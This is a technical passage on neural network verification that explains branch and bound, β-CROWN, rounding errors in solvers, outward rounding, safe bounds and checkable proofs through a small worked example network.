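### Branch and bound

DeepGO and DeepGame use only a Lipschitz constant to limit how far the outputs can change between the inputs they run. A method that uses the network's weights can instead compute upper bounds with the relaxations from the previous section and recompute them on each piece. *A Unified View of Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (Bunel, Turkaslan and colleagues, 2017) describes this as branch and bound, a standard optimisation technique. Each version is defined by how it chooses the next piece, splits it and computes its bounds.

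Here is branch and bound on the small network, using bounds from interval arithmetic, which are the loosest. Each step halves the piece with the highest bound.

| Piece that the method splits | Upper bounds on the two halves | Upper bound on g |
|---|---|---|
| none | none | 1 |
| −1 to 1 | 0 and 1 | 1 |
| 0 to 1 | 0.5 and 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 to 1 | 0.75 and 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 to 0.75 | 0.625 and 0.5 | 0.625 |
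| 0.5 to 0.625 | 0.5625 and 0.5 | 0.5625 |

After three splits, the method proves that g stays below 0.8, and after five, it proves that g stays below 0.6. If the method also runs the network at the midpoint of each piece, it tests x = 0.5 when it examines the piece from 0 to 1. The score there is 0.5, which disproves the claim that g stays below 0.4.

The difficult piece is always the one that starts at 0.5. If its width is h, the first ReLU's output can be as high as 0.5 + h and the second's as low as 0, so the upper bound is 0.5 + h. Proving that g stays below 0.6 takes a width of 1/16. No width is small enough to prove that g is at most 0.5, and splitting at other points doesn't help, because any piece that contains 0.5 and extends past it has an upper bound above 0.5.

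Cutting the whole region into pieces of width 1/16 would have produced 32 pieces. Branch and bound finished with six because it refined only the part that needed it, and this saving is its main advantage over a fixed grid.

### Deciding a threshold

Finding the maximum of g takes more work than deciding whether it is below c. Bunel and colleagues point out that the same algorithm solves the easier problem if it starts with c as its lower bound. It can then discard every piece whose upper bound is below c, without finding the piece's maximum score, and it can stop as soon as any input scores c or more. For each piece, it only needs to use a solver to check whether the relaxation allows a score of c or more, and it can discard the piece if it doesn't.

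This saves more work when the margin between c and the true maximum is larger. With interval bounds on the small network, a threshold of 0.8 takes three splits, 0.6 takes five, 0.51 takes eight and 0.501 takes eleven. The number of splits grows slowly here because there is only one input and one sharp peak. With many inputs, or many places where the score comes close to its maximum, far more pieces stay open.

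Bunel and colleagues saw the effect when they changed one feature of a problem at a time. All the methods took longer with more inputs, wider layers, and smaller margins. The margin mattered whether the property was true or false. Since every solver slowed down in a similar way, they suggest that some properties are hard for any solver.

### Reluplex and Planet as branch and bound

Bunel and colleagues also showed that existing solvers fit this scheme. Reluplex and Planet split the problem by fixing a ReLU on or off, and each case is a piece. Finding that a case has no solution is equivalent to discarding a piece because its upper bound is below c. Reluplex's repairs correspond to the search for a high-scoring input, because a successful repair produces a counterexample.

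Seen this way, Reluplex and Planet have weaknesses that are easy to fix. For a ReLU that can still switch, Reluplex limits the output only by its largest possible value, which allows a score of 1 on the small network. Planet uses the triangle relaxation, which allows 0.75, but it builds the relaxation once and doesn't tighten the neurons' ranges after each split. Bunel and colleagues wrote a version that keeps Planet's ReLU splitting and relaxation but recomputes the relaxation for every piece, and it did much better than Planet.

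They then tried splitting the inputs instead. Their best version, BaBSB, tests a cut through each input with a fast, loose bound and makes the cut that looks most useful. On 188 properties of the ACAS Xu aircraft networks, it settled 98.4% with an hour for each property, while Reluplex settled 79.3% with two hours. On a sample of 20 properties, BaBSB took an average of 1.81 seconds for each piece, against 0.30 for Reluplex and 0.0015 for Planet, but it needed far fewer pieces. Most of the gain came from the tighter bounds and the choice of cut. Splitting inputs instead of ReLUs made little difference by itself, but it allowed the fast bound that guided the cuts.

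### Splitting inputs or ReLUs

The ACAS Xu networks have only five inputs, but an image has hundreds or thousands, and halving the range of each of 784 pixels once would create 2^784 pieces. Splitting ReLUs avoids this because the number of cases depends on how many ReLUs can switch between active and inactive within the region, and that number can be small even when every pixel varies. *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019), a longer version of the work by Bunel and colleagues, introduced a rule for choosing which ReLU to split and reported that it succeeded on convolutional networks where earlier methods often failed.

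Splitting ReLUs is also guaranteed to finish, because there are finitely many on-off combinations and a linear program can find the exact maximum for each. Splitting inputs may go on forever, as the interval example shows.

With the triangle relaxation, the small network needs only one split, at x = 0, where the first ReLU switches. The mixed-integer solver made the same split earlier and got the same bounds, 0 on the left and 0.5 on the right. Running the network at x = 0.5 gives a lower bound of 0.5, which settles all four questions without splitting the second ReLU.

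A complete method needs an exact answer on each final piece, because bounds can stay loose even after every ReLU is fixed. When both ReLUs are on, x runs from 0.5 to 1 and the score g is 1 − x, with a maximum of 0.5. But interval arithmetic uses only the separate ranges of the two ReLU outputs, 0.5 to 1 for the first and 0 to 1 for the second, so it returns an upper bound of 1. No ReLU is left to split, and the method still can't decide whether g stays below 0.8.

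### How β-CROWN uses the splits

Linear programs give exact answers on the final pieces but are slow, and a large problem can involve hundreds of thousands of pieces. CROWN's backward substitution is much faster, particularly on a graphics processor, but its last step maximises a linear function over the whole box of inputs, including inputs that a split has excluded.

Suppose the method has split the second ReLU of the small network and is working on the case where it is off, so 2x − 1 ≤ 0. The score is then just the output of the first ReLU, and CROWN's upper line gives

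g ≤ (x + 1)/2.

Over the box from −1 to 1, this has a maximum of 1 at x = 1, which is outside the piece because the piece ends at 0.5.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, solved this by adding a multiple of the split condition to the bound:

g ≤ (x + 1)/2 + β(1 − 2x), for any β ≥ 0.

The bound stays valid inside the piece because 1 − 2x is never negative there, so the extra term never lowers the bound. The term does lower the bound outside the piece, where the bound doesn't need to hold. With β = 0.25, the x terms cancel and the bound is 0.75 everywhere.

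The same trick tightens the neurons' ranges. Within the piece, x is at most x + β(1 − 2x), and β = 0.5 gives x ≤ 0.5. The first ReLU's input then runs from −1 to 0.5, so its upper line drops to (x + 1)/3. Adding β(1 − 2x) to this line with β = 1/6 gives a bound of exactly 0.5. On the other piece, where the second ReLU is on, the split condition requires x to be at least 0.5. The first ReLU is therefore on too, so the score is 1 − x, and β = 0.5 again gives a bound of 0.5.

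In a real network, each split ReLU has its own β, and the substitution carries the extra terms back through the layers. β-CROWN adjusts all the β values, along with the slopes α, by gradient ascent. Any β values of zero or more give a valid bound, so the adjustment can stop at any time. If the neurons' ranges stay fixed, the best values give the same bound as a linear program that includes the split conditions. The bound can be tighter than the linear program's if the method also improves the ranges, as in the example.

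The β terms also detect pieces that contain no inputs. Suppose the first ReLU is off and the second is on, which would require x to be at most 0 and at least 0.5. CROWN computes a bound of 3 for this impossible case and can't discard it. With the extra terms, the bound is

(1 − 2x) + β₁(−x) + β₂(2x − 1).

Choosing β₁ = 2 and β₂ = 2 makes this −1 for every x, and larger values lower it without limit. No real score can be below every number, so the piece must be empty. Wang and colleagues say this is why branch and bound with ReLU splits is complete when the bounds come from β-CROWN but not when they come from plain CROWN.

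They compared their method with others on three CIFAR-10 networks, with 100 properties for each and a one-hour limit. The table shows the results for one of the networks. The methods in the first two rows use the same rule for choosing which ReLU to split.

| Method | Mean time | Mean number of branches | Timeouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear programs | 2,368 s | 1,021 | 36% |
| β-CROWN | 226 s | 509,609 | 6% |
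| β-CROWN with a better splitting rule | 118 s | 208,018 | 3% |

The times for linear programs come from an earlier paper and a different computer, so part of the speed-up is due to hardware. Even so, the balance between time per piece and number of pieces has shifted since 2017. Bunel and colleagues took longer on each piece but gained by needing fewer of them, while β-CROWN gained by processing each piece so quickly that it could handle hundreds of times as many.

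The competition winner, α,β-CROWN, uses bound propagation with adjustable slopes, ReLU splits with β terms, and cutting planes, as Ladner and colleagues describe. A later addition, GenBaB, extends the splitting to other non-linear functions. For smaller networks, the tool also tightens the neurons' ranges with α-CROWN and then passes a mixed-integer program to a general-purpose solver.

### One program, three guarantees

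Where does such a program belong in the classification? On the small network, a single run of branch and bound with the triangle relaxation passes through three of the classes:

| Moment | What the program has proved | Guarantee if it stops there |
|---|---|---|
| after the first relaxation | g is at most 0.75 | one-sided |
| after it also runs the network at the relaxation's peak | the true maximum is between 0.5 and 0.75 | converging, stopped early |
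| after it splits the first ReLU | the true maximum is 0.5 | deterministic, for any threshold |

Mixed-integer solvers work the same way. While they run, they report the best solution found so far and a bound that no solution can exceed, and they finish when the two meet. Huang and colleagues classify these solvers as deterministic in their survey, but that description is accurate only when the run has finished.

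Stopping these programs early is normal, and it gave the best one-sided results in tests by Wang and colleagues. They ran β-CROWN, a complete method, as a one-sided method by stopping it before it finished. On a small convolutional network for MNIST, plain CROWN proved robustness for 15.8% of the images. β-CROWN with splitting proved it for 72.7%, in an average of 7 seconds per image, and an attack put the upper limit for any method at 73.2%. On another MNIST network, β-CROWN proved 70.5% in an average of 21 seconds per image, while a semidefinite relaxation, one of the tightest one-sided methods, proved 43.4% and took more than 20 hours per image.

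The classification therefore works as a description of what is guaranteed when a program stops, but not as a way of sorting algorithms into separate groups. Two programs can search in the same way and still provide different guarantees. A branch-and-bound program that keeps a numerical bound for every piece can report an interval for the maximum whenever the user interrupts it. Reluplex only checks whether each case has a solution, so it can't report anything about the maximum until it has ruled out every case or found a counterexample.

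Some methods also give weaker guarantees than their class suggests. The survey lists DeepGO and DLV under converging bounds, but to prove that a property holds, DeepGO needs a proven Lipschitz constant and DLV needs a grid shown to be fine enough.

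## Rounding errors inside the verifier

Most verifiers calculate in floating point, so they can return a wrong verdict about the real-number network even when the mathematics behind them is correct. Huang and colleagues prefer one-sided methods partly for this reason, citing their "potential to avoid floating point issues" found in constraint solvers. Bounding methods avoid these issues only if their programmers build in protection against rounding errors. This protection loses very little precision, but many programmers haven't included it.

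### How a solver loses accuracy

Reluplex and mixed-integer solvers use the simplex method for the linear part of the problem. At every pivot, the method rewrites its equations, which involves dividing by a coefficient. Floating-point arithmetic rounds the new coefficients, and the next pivot starts from the rounded values, so errors can build up over thousands of pivots. Dividing by a very small number makes these errors much larger. If a coefficient should be 0.001 but earlier errors have made it 0.0011, dividing 1 by it gives about 909 instead of 1,000.

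The regular error checks described earlier give Reluplex some protection, and it also avoids pivots that divide by extremely small numbers where possible. To measure the error, it puts the current values of the free variables into the original equations, calculates the other variables, and adds up the differences from their stored values. If the total is too large, it rebuilds the current equations, using far fewer pivots than it took to reach them. Most of the aircraft experiments needed no more than two rebuilds.

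These checks suggest the errors usually stayed small, but they don't cover everything a proof depends on. Reluplex rules out a case when the bounds on a variable contradict each other, and it derives those bounds from the current, rounded equations. A slightly wrong bound could therefore rule out a case that contains a counterexample, and measuring the error later would not restore that case.

### Tolerances and the constant M

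Rounding errors would make a solver reject correct solutions if it required every constraint to hold exactly, so solvers allow small violations. Common settings let a constraint be violated by up to 10^−6 and count a value as a whole number if it is within 10^−5 of one.

Small tolerances can have large effects. In the mixed-integer encoding of the small network g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1), one of the constraints on the first ReLU is

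h₁ ≤ x + M(1 − a₁),

where a₁ is 1 if the ReLU is on. Huang and colleagues write that M can be treated as infinite, which is harmless in exact arithmetic. Now let M be 10,000 and the integrality tolerance 10^−5. The solver accepts a₁ = 0.99999 as a 1, so the constraint becomes

h₁ ≤ x + 10,000 × 0.00001 = x + 0.1.

At x = 0.5, the solver can set h₁ to 0.6 and h₂ to 0, so it reports a maximum of 0.6 when the true maximum is 0.5. If the user asks whether g stays below 0.6, the solver reports a violation, although the claim is true by a margin of 0.1.

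The tight bounds that Tjeng and colleagues compute for each neuron reduce this error as well as speeding up the search. For this ReLU, the bounds replace M with 1, so the same tolerance raises the maximum only to 0.50001. In a deep network, however, the weights of later layers can magnify even an error this small.

### False alarms and false proofs

The wrong verdict in this example is a false alarm. It is easy to detect, because running the network on the solver's supposed counterexample, x = 0.5, gives a score of 0.5, not 0.6. Rounding in the running network can complicate this check when the score is very close to the threshold. Rejecting the counterexample doesn't prove the property, because the solver may have stopped at the spurious solution without looking for a real one. The verifier should then continue the search or answer "unknown".

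A false proof is more dangerous than a false counterexample because the output doesn't reveal the error. The solver reports that the constraints have no solution, even if it has wrongly discarded one. Cordeiro and colleagues point out that checking such a claim takes a more complicated proof and checker than checking a counterexample.

Tolerances mostly cause false alarms, because they let the solver consider values that the network can't produce, but they can also prevent false proofs. For example, the claim that g always stays below 0.5 fails only at x = 0.5. When the second ReLU is off, x can be at most 0.5, and a counterexample needs x to be at least 0.5. If rounding raises the lower limit to 0.5000001, no x meets both conditions, so a solver without tolerances would discard the case and accept the false claim. A solver with a tolerance of 10^−6 still finds x = 0.5. This works only while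 the accumulated error is smaller than the tolerance, which an ordinary solver doesn't prove.

*Analyzing the numerical correctness of branch-and-bound decisions for mixed-integer programming* (2024) identifies three decisions that a branch-and-bound solver's correctness depends on: accepting a solution as whole-numbered, declaring that a piece of the problem has no solution, and discarding a piece because it can't beat the best solution so far. The study rechecks each decision in exact arithmetic after a run of the solver SCIP, since even a correct final answer can rest on unjustified steps. In verification, a mistake in the first decision leads to a false alarm, and a mistake in either of the others can lead to a false proof.

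Errors can also enter before the search starts or when the user reads the result. The table lists the main routes.

| Error | Effect | Likely wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|
| A value of a₁ near 1 counts as 1 | The solver allows neuron outputs that the network can't produce | false alarm |
| A constraint slips by up to its tolerance | The same | false alarm |
| Rounding makes a piece look empty | The solver discards a real counterexample | false proof |
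| Rounding makes the upper bound on a piece too low | The same | false proof |
| The range computed for a neuron is slightly too narrow | The encoding leaves out values that the network produces | false proof |
| The user takes the best solution found as the exact maximum | The reported maximum may be too low | false proof |

The last route exists because solvers usually stop before their two bounds meet. *A hybrid branch-and-bound approach for exact rational mixed-integer programming* (Cook, Koch and colleagues, 2013) gives the example of Cplex, a commercial solver that stopped once the relative gap was below 0.001. Such a solver could stop on the small network with a best score of 0.4996 and an upper bound of 0.5. A user who treated 0.4996 as the maximum would wrongly conclude that g stays below 0.4998. Comparing the threshold with the upper bound avoids this mistake, as long as rounding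 hasn't made that bound too low.

### Problems that solvers got wrong

It might seem that only badly scaled problems with huge constants cause trouble. Neumaier and Shcherbina (2004), in *Safe bounds in linear and mixed-integer linear programming*, showed that solvers can return wrong answers even when the data are small whole numbers. One of their examples defeated many of the leading solvers of the time. The full problem appears in GAMS's *Rounding Problems in MIPs*, an entry in the model library of a company that makes optimisation software. The task is to make x₂₀ as large as possible, where x₁ to x₂₀ are whole numbers that satisfy:

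- 7x₁ − x₂ ≥ 5
- −6x_{i−1} + 7x_i − x_{i+1} ≥ 7 if i is even, or −7 if i is odd, for each i from 2 to 19
- −6x₁₈ − 17x₁₉ + 3x₂₀ ≥ −23

The first 13 variables can be at most 10, and the others at most one million. The only solution is 1, 2, 1, 2 and so on, so the answer is x₂₀ = 2.

The difficulty appears when the solver relaxes the problem by allowing fractions. If x₁ exceeds 1 by a tiny amount t, the constraints let x₂ exceed 2 by 7t and x₃ exceed 1 by 43t, with each excess about six times the one before. For x₂₀ the factor is about 7 × 10^14, so a t of about 1.4 × 10^−9 is enough for x₂₀ to reach one million.

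In this relaxed solution, the first five variables are so close to whole numbers that a solver with a tolerance of 10^−5 would accept them as whole. The last constraint involves terms of up to three million and holds by a margin of only about 5 × 10^−9. That margin is roughly a dozen times the spacing between neighbouring double-precision numbers of that size, so a few rounding errors can make the solver wrong about whether the constraint holds.

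GAMS recommends tight upper limits on the variables, much as a smaller M helps with ReLUs. If a solver misses the only valid solution and reports that none exists, it makes the same mistake as a verifier that returns a false proof.

Chip design is a closer parallel to network verification. Cook and colleagues describe 98 problems used to check whether a circuit can malfunction. A solution is a fault in the design, and if there are no solutions, the circuit is proved correct. One circuit was correct by construction, but SCIP and Cplex returned solutions for it, with the values 83, 84 and 91 under different settings. All three were false alarms, because each solution broke the constraints by an amount within the solvers' tolerances.

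On another problem, from a general test collection, Cplex reported that no solution existed, and the collection's maintainers believed this. But when the user switched off presolving, which simplifies a problem before the search, Cplex quickly found a solution. Both cases come from solver versions more than a decade old, but they show that the two kinds of error occur in practice and can depend on the settings.

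*Towards Continuous Constraint Programming for Sound Neural Network Verification* (Tsao and Talbot, 2026) presents a numerical error in Gurobi as a soundness problem, but its evidence is weaker than its conclusion suggests. Tsao and Talbot gave six equations with sines and cosines to Gurobi and to IBEX, a solver that returns intervals guaranteed to contain a true solution. Three of Gurobi's six values fell outside the closest set of intervals from IBEX, but by less than 4 × 10^−14, which is far less than the usual tolerances. The test shows that Gurobi's solution was not exact, but an error of this size would change a verdict only if the threshold was extremely close to the true maximum.

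### Wrong results from Reluplex

According to Huang and colleagues, *Output Range Analysis for Deep Feedforward Neural Networks* (Dutta, Jha and colleagues, 2018) reported several "false positive" results from Reluplex and suggested that an unsound floating-point implementation may have caused them. It is unclear whether "false positive" here means a counterexample that doesn't exist or a proof that doesn't hold. The report supports the view that Reluplex's checks were not enough, but it doesn't show how often they failed.

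An earlier version of the paper, *Output Range Analysis for Deep Neural Networks* (2017), describes a different problem. It compared Reluplex with Sherlock on randomly generated networks, and many Reluplex runs ended before the time limit because the solver reported an error. Such a run wastes time but doesn't mislead anyone, since it returns no verdict.

The comparison also shows how a single wrong verdict can make the final result wrong. The researchers used binary search to get output ranges from Reluplex's verdicts to within 0.01, which works only if every verdict is right. Suppose the small network's maximum lies between 0 and 1, and a solver wrongly reports that g stays below 0.45. The search then continues between 0 and 0.45, and every later interval excludes the true maximum, even if all later verdicts are correct.

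### Outward rounding

Rounding every lower bound down and every upper bound up can protect one-sided methods from rounding errors. Standard floating-point hardware can round in a chosen direction, so this needs no extra digits.

To see the difference, take the small network on inputs from −1 to 0.5. The second ReLU is off there, the score is ReLU(x), and CROWN's upper line is (x + 1)/3, which correctly gives a maximum of 0.5 at x = 0.5. Now suppose that the computer can store only three decimal places, so it has to round 1/3:

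- Rounding to the nearest value gives 0.333(x + 1). At x = 0.5 this is 0.4995, which is below the real score. The line is no longer an upper bound, and it would "prove" the false claim that g always stays below 0.5.
- Rounding up gives 0.334(x + 1), which is 0.501 at x = 0.5. This bound is slightly loose but true. It still proves that g stays below 0.6, and it leaves the claim about 0.5 unknown.

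The same reasoning applies to a whole network, layer by layer to the output. If the computed range of every neuron in one layer contains all the values that the neuron can take, interval arithmetic without rounding would give valid ranges for the next layer, and outward rounding can only widen them. Szász and colleagues prove the central step for sums, which is that the rounded interval always contains the exact result, whatever the order in which the program adds the terms. The verifier must also round outwards any limit of the input region that has no exact binary form, such as 0.1.

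Methods that use linear bounds need slightly more care, because rounding a slope up raises the line where the input is positive but lowers it where the input is negative. DeepPoly builds its linear expressions first and then evaluates them with interval arithmetic. DeepZ, which uses zonotopes, widens its result to cover rounding errors, so on a plain sum it gives a strictly wider interval than ordinary interval arithmetic. Both tools aim to bound the real-number network correctly even though they compute in floating point.

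α-CROWN and β-CROWN can search for good values of α and β with ordinary rounding, because every allowed value gives a valid bound. Only the calculations that produce the bounds from the chosen values need outward rounding.

### A test of the survey's claim

Szász and colleagues compared bounding methods with solvers directly, using a network that Zombori and colleagues designed in 2021 to trigger numerical errors inside verifiers. The network contains a backdoor, a hidden part that can change its answers, so a correct verifier should not certify it as robust. The table shows whether each tool detected the backdoor on the first 100 MNIST test images. All the tools used double precision.

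| Tool | Approach | Detected the backdoor? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepZ | zonotopes | yes |
| DeepPoly | linear bounds | yes |
| β-CROWN | linear bounds and splitting | yes |
| GCP-CROWN | linear bounds, splitting and cutting planes | yes |
| MN-BaB | linear bounds, multi-neuron relaxations and splitting | no |
| MIPVerify | interval bounds, then a mixed-integer solver | no |
| RefinePoly | DeepPoly, then a mixed-integer solver | no |
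| RefineZono | DeepZ, then a mixed-integer solver | Gurobi stopped with an error |

RefinePoly starts from DeepPoly's bounds and adds a mixed-integer solver to settle the cases those bounds leave open, which is intended to make the tool complete. DeepPoly detected the backdoor by itself but RefinePoly missed it, so adding the solver made the tool unsound on this network.

This supports the claim by Huang and colleagues, but the test used only one network, which was built to attack solvers. MN-BaB is also hard to classify as either a solver or a bounding method. Szász and colleagues say the attack works on tools that use optimisation "in some form", a broader group than tools that pass the problem to a mixed-integer solver.

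### Bounding tools that use ordinary rounding

Passing that test doesn't show that a tool rounds outwards. If a bound is loose by 0.1, a rounding error of one millionth doesn't make it invalid, so a tool with ordinary rounding can be right on most problems. But the tool isn't strictly sound, because nothing guarantees that the looseness exceeds the rounding error. Jia and Rinard (2020) write in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* that many verifiers model floating-point arithmetic inaccurately without thoroughly discussing the consequences.

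Speed is one reason a verifier may not account for its own rounding errors. PyRAT, a verifier based on zonotopes, rounds outwards when it runs on a CPU. Its faster GPU version loses the guarantee this provides because it relies on PyTorch, which doesn't let a program choose the direction of rounding. Tsao and Talbot note that some bound-propagation tools already round outwards on GPUs, so the hardware doesn't prevent it.

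Tsao and Talbot compared several verifiers on nine problems from a benchmark with known answers, giving each tool five minutes per problem. They switched off the attacks that tools normally run first to find counterexamples, so that the verdicts would depend on the verification. Two of the smallest problems had real counterexamples, which three tools found. The GPU version of PyRAT and the CPU run of α,β-CROWN wrongly returned "holds" for both problems. On a GPU, α,β-CROWN returned "unknown" for one and wrongly returned "holds" for the other. In the 2025 competition, with its attacks switched on, α,β-CROWN had made no mistakes on this benchmark.

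The CPU version of PyRAT gave no wrong verdicts, but it settled only one of the nine problems. Tsao and Talbot blame the time spent repeatedly switching the processor's rounding direction. The CPU version ran out of time on the two problems that the GPU version got wrong, so the comparison doesn't show directly that outward rounding would have corrected those verdicts.

The researchers attribute the false proofs to rounding, but they didn't rule out an ordinary programming error or a setting that works badly without the attacks. Their account also conflicts with that of Szász and colleagues, who write that tools such as CROWN deal with floating-point errors and bound the real-number network correctly. Szász and colleagues may be describing the method, which could use outward rounding, rather than the implementation, which may not use it. α,β-CROWN also runs on PyTorch, so it has the same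 limitation as PyRAT's GPU version. Related double-precision verifiers passed the backdoor test, which is evidence that α,β-CROWN's errors are usually harmless but not that its bounds are always valid.

### A limit on how far bounds can converge

Outward rounding keeps converging bounds valid but stops them from meeting. Splitting a region reduces the error from the width of each piece, but not the rounding error, which depends on the size of the numbers and how many operations the network needs.

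A rough calculation shows the scale. In single precision, rounding outwards can move a result by up to one part in 2^23, or about 1.2 × 10^−7. Suppose that a neuron adds up 784 terms, one for each pixel of an MNIST image, and no running total exceeds 10. Each end of the neuron's range can then move by up to

784 × 10 × 1.2 × 10^−7 ≈ 0.0009,

even if the region has shrunk to a single image. Later layers can make this larger or smaller. In double precision, the same calculation gives about 2 × 10^−12. These are worst cases, and typical errors are smaller, but a guarantee has to allow for them.

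The lower bound has the same limitation. The verifier computes it by running the network on an input, and must round the resulting score down for the bound to hold for the real-number network. The gap between the bounds therefore cannot shrink below a minimum that depends on the network and the numerical precision.

In exact arithmetic, as explained earlier, converging bounds always settle the question unless the true maximum equals the threshold. With outward rounding, they may also fail when the true maximum is very close to the threshold. Rounding limits how small the gap between the bounds can get, but for most practical purposes this limit is far smaller than the gap needed. Ruan and colleagues stopped at a gap of 0.01 in their comparison with Reluplex and Sherlock, and Sherlock's tolerance was 0.001, both far larger than double-precision rounding errors. A user who needs a gap below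 the limit has to calculate with more digits.

With ordinary rounding, the bounds can appear to meet, or even cross. In the three-digit example, the faulty upper bound was 0.4995, but running the network at x = 0.5 gives a score of 0.5, which is a lower bound. Correct bounds can't cross in exact arithmetic, so a crossing shows that there is a mistake. A solver that returns only "holds" gives no such warning. But the bounds cross only if the program tests an input that scores above the faulty bound, so the absence of a crossing doesn't prove they are correct.

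### Why a bound can absorb an error

Suppose a program computes a value V that is within e of the true maximum M. Then M is guaranteed to be at most V + e. With a larger e, this bound is still true but less useful, because it proves that M is below a given threshold in fewer cases.

A verdict can't be adjusted in this way, because there is nothing between "holds" and "violated". The program can justify "holds" if V + e is below the threshold c, and "violated" if V − e is at or above c. Otherwise, the error allows both possibilities. With V = 0.5 and e = 0.001, the program can show that the small network's score always stays below 0.6 and doesn't always stay below 0.4, but it can't decide whether the score always stays below 0.5. It then has to guess unless it can answer "unknown", which lets it be sound but not complete.

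Ordinary solvers also give no value for e, because they compare approximate values with fixed tolerances without calculating a limit on the total error. They also make many yes-or-no decisions, such as whether a piece is empty, and a wrong decision can permanently remove part of the problem. A bounding method with outward rounding handles the equivalent decision safely. If a neuron's true input never exceeds zero but its rounded range runs from −0.5 to 0.0000001, the method treats the ReLU as undecided and gets a slightly looser bound.

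The asymmetry therefore comes from how a program answers and tracks errors, not from whether it is called a solver. Neumaier and Shcherbina showed how to calculate a safe bound from a solver's approximate output. Tsao and Talbot built JET, a constraint solver that rounds outwards throughout. It splits the input region, discards a piece only when its rounded intervals exclude a counterexample, and runs the network at the middle of each remaining piece. JET sets aside any unsettled piece that becomes narrower than 10^−6, and answers "unknown" if such pieces remain and it has found no counterexample. It made no mistakes on the nine benchmark problems, but settled only two and ran out of time on the other seven.

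## Exact arithmetic and proofs that a second program can check

JET rounds outwards at every step and is slow. A verifier can instead let an ordinary solver search in fast floating-point arithmetic, then confirm the answer with a separate calculation that rounding errors can't invalidate. Checking a proof usually takes far less work than finding it, so limiting the careful arithmetic to the check saves time.

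### A safe bound from an inaccurate solver

Neumaier and Shcherbina's safe bound starts from the approximate output of a linear programming solver, which includes a multiplier for each constraint along with the answer. Scaling each constraint by its multiplier and adding the results gives a single inequality. With the best multipliers, the bound in this inequality equals the exact maximum.

The small network g(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(2x − 1) gives an example with two variables, x and g. Both lie between −1 and 1, and the inequalities that took the earlier bound past the convex relaxation barrier are:

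- 3g − x ≤ 1
- g + x ≤ 1

The best multipliers are 0.25 and 0.25. The x terms cancel, and the sum is g ≤ 0.5.

Now suppose the solver returns 0.24 and 0.25. The sum is then

0.97g + 0.01x ≤ 0.49.

A program that treated the multipliers as exact would report a maximum of 0.49, which is too low. The safe method also bounds the terms missing from the left-hand side, 0.03g − 0.01x. Since g is at most 1 and x is at least −1, these terms add at most 0.03 + 0.01 = 0.04. The safe bound is therefore 0.53, which is slightly loose but correct, and still proves that g stays below 0.6.

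In general, let v be the list of variables, with each v_i between l_i and u_i. Let the constraints be Av ≤ b, and write the score as s·v, a weighted sum of the variables. For any multipliers y that are zero or more, the leftover coefficients are r = s − Aᵀy, and

s·v = y·(Av) + r·v ≤ y·b + Σ max(r_i l_i, r_i u_i).

The right-hand side is the safe bound. It is valid however inaccurate the solver was, because the argument does not assume that the multipliers are close to optimal. With both multipliers at zero, the example gives a bound of 1, the top of g's range. The program has to round outwards only when it computes the leftovers and the final sum, and it can ignore the errors from thousands of pivots. It also needs a valid finite range for every variable, which bound propagation with outward rounding can supply.

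A branch-and-bound verifier can compute a safe bound for every piece. If all the bounds are below the threshold and the pieces cover the region, the property holds. This verdict rests on one-sided bounds, each of which already accounts for its own rounding error. The same formula can confirm that a piece is empty. The program sets the score to zero everywhere, and if the safe bound is then negative, no values can satisfy the constraints.

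Sometimes the solver's estimate for a piece is below the threshold but the safe bound isn't. The verifier then has to split the piece again, calculate with more digits or return "unknown".

### Exact fractions

Exact arithmetic removes rounding error instead of bounding it. Every floating-point weight is a fraction, so converting the network loses nothing. For example, the single-precision number closest to 0.4 is exactly 13,421,773/33,554,432. But adding or multiplying fractions tends to produce fractions with more digits, and simplex combines fractions at every pivot, so the numbers can grow until each operation is slow.

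The tenfold slowdown that Katz and colleagues gave for exact arithmetic is a minimum, and whole solvers can be much slower. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) reports that cvc5, an SMT solver that calculates exactly, settled none of the ACAS Xu aircraft queries within two hours. Exact arithmetic is only part of the reason, because general-purpose SMT solvers also handle ReLUs inefficiently.

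Solvers find exact answers faster when they use exact arithmetic sparingly. Cook and colleagues built a mixed-integer solver that searches in floating point, confirms its decisions with safe bounds where possible, and solves a linear program exactly only when necessary. On general optimisation problems, it was only moderately slower than a comparable floating-point solver.

### What a proof of "holds" contains

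A proof of "holds" has to cover the whole region, unlike a counterexample, so it is a tree that follows the solver's search. Each branching point splits a ReLU into its on and off cases, and each leaf contains a short algebraic proof that its case is impossible.

The proof at each leaf relies on Farkas' lemma, a standard result about linear constraints. In the form that Isac, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Neural Network Verification with Proof Production*, adapted for verifiers, the constraints are equations with zero on the right-hand side, and each variable v_j has a range from l_j to u_j. Exactly one of the following is true:

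- Some values within the ranges satisfy all the equations.
- There are multipliers for which the weighted sum of the equations' left-hand sides, Σ c_j v_j, is negative everywhere within the ranges.

The largest value of the sum is easy to compute, because each variable with a positive coefficient goes to the top of its range and each with a negative coefficient goes to the bottom. The test is therefore

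Σ c_j u_j (over positive c_j) + Σ c_j l_j (over negative c_j) < 0.

If the test succeeds, the case is impossible, because any solution would make the weighted sum zero. The lemma also guarantees that suitable multipliers exist for every impossible case, so every leaf whose claim is true has a proof.

### Checking a leaf by hand

Take the claim that the small network stays below 0.6. As before, p is the input to the second ReLU, and h₁ and h₂ are the two ReLU outputs. A counterexample needs g ≥ 0.6 and has to satisfy

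- h₁ − h₂ − g = 0
- p + 1 − 2x = 0.

(The constant 1 counts as a variable whose range is from 1 to 1.) Switching the first ReLU on adds the equation x − h₁ = 0, and switching the second on adds h₂ − p = 0. Three leaves cover every case:

| Leaf | Ranges that matter | Weighted sum | Largest value |
|---|---|---|---|
| first ReLU off | h₁ = 0, h₂ ≥ 0, g ≥ 0.6 | h₁ − h₂ − g | −0.6 |
| first on, second off | p ≤ 0, h₂ = 0, g ≥ 0.6 | 0.5 + 0.5p − h₂ − g | −0.1 |
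| both on | p ≥ 0, g ≥ 0.6 | 0.5 − 0.5p − g | −0.1 |

For the middle leaf, the checker adds the first equation, half of the second, and x − h₁ = 0. The terms in h₁ and x cancel, leaving the sum in the table. Its largest value is 0.5 + 0 − 0 − 0.6 = −0.1, but the equations require it to be zero, so the case is impossible. The same check on the other two leaves completes the proof.

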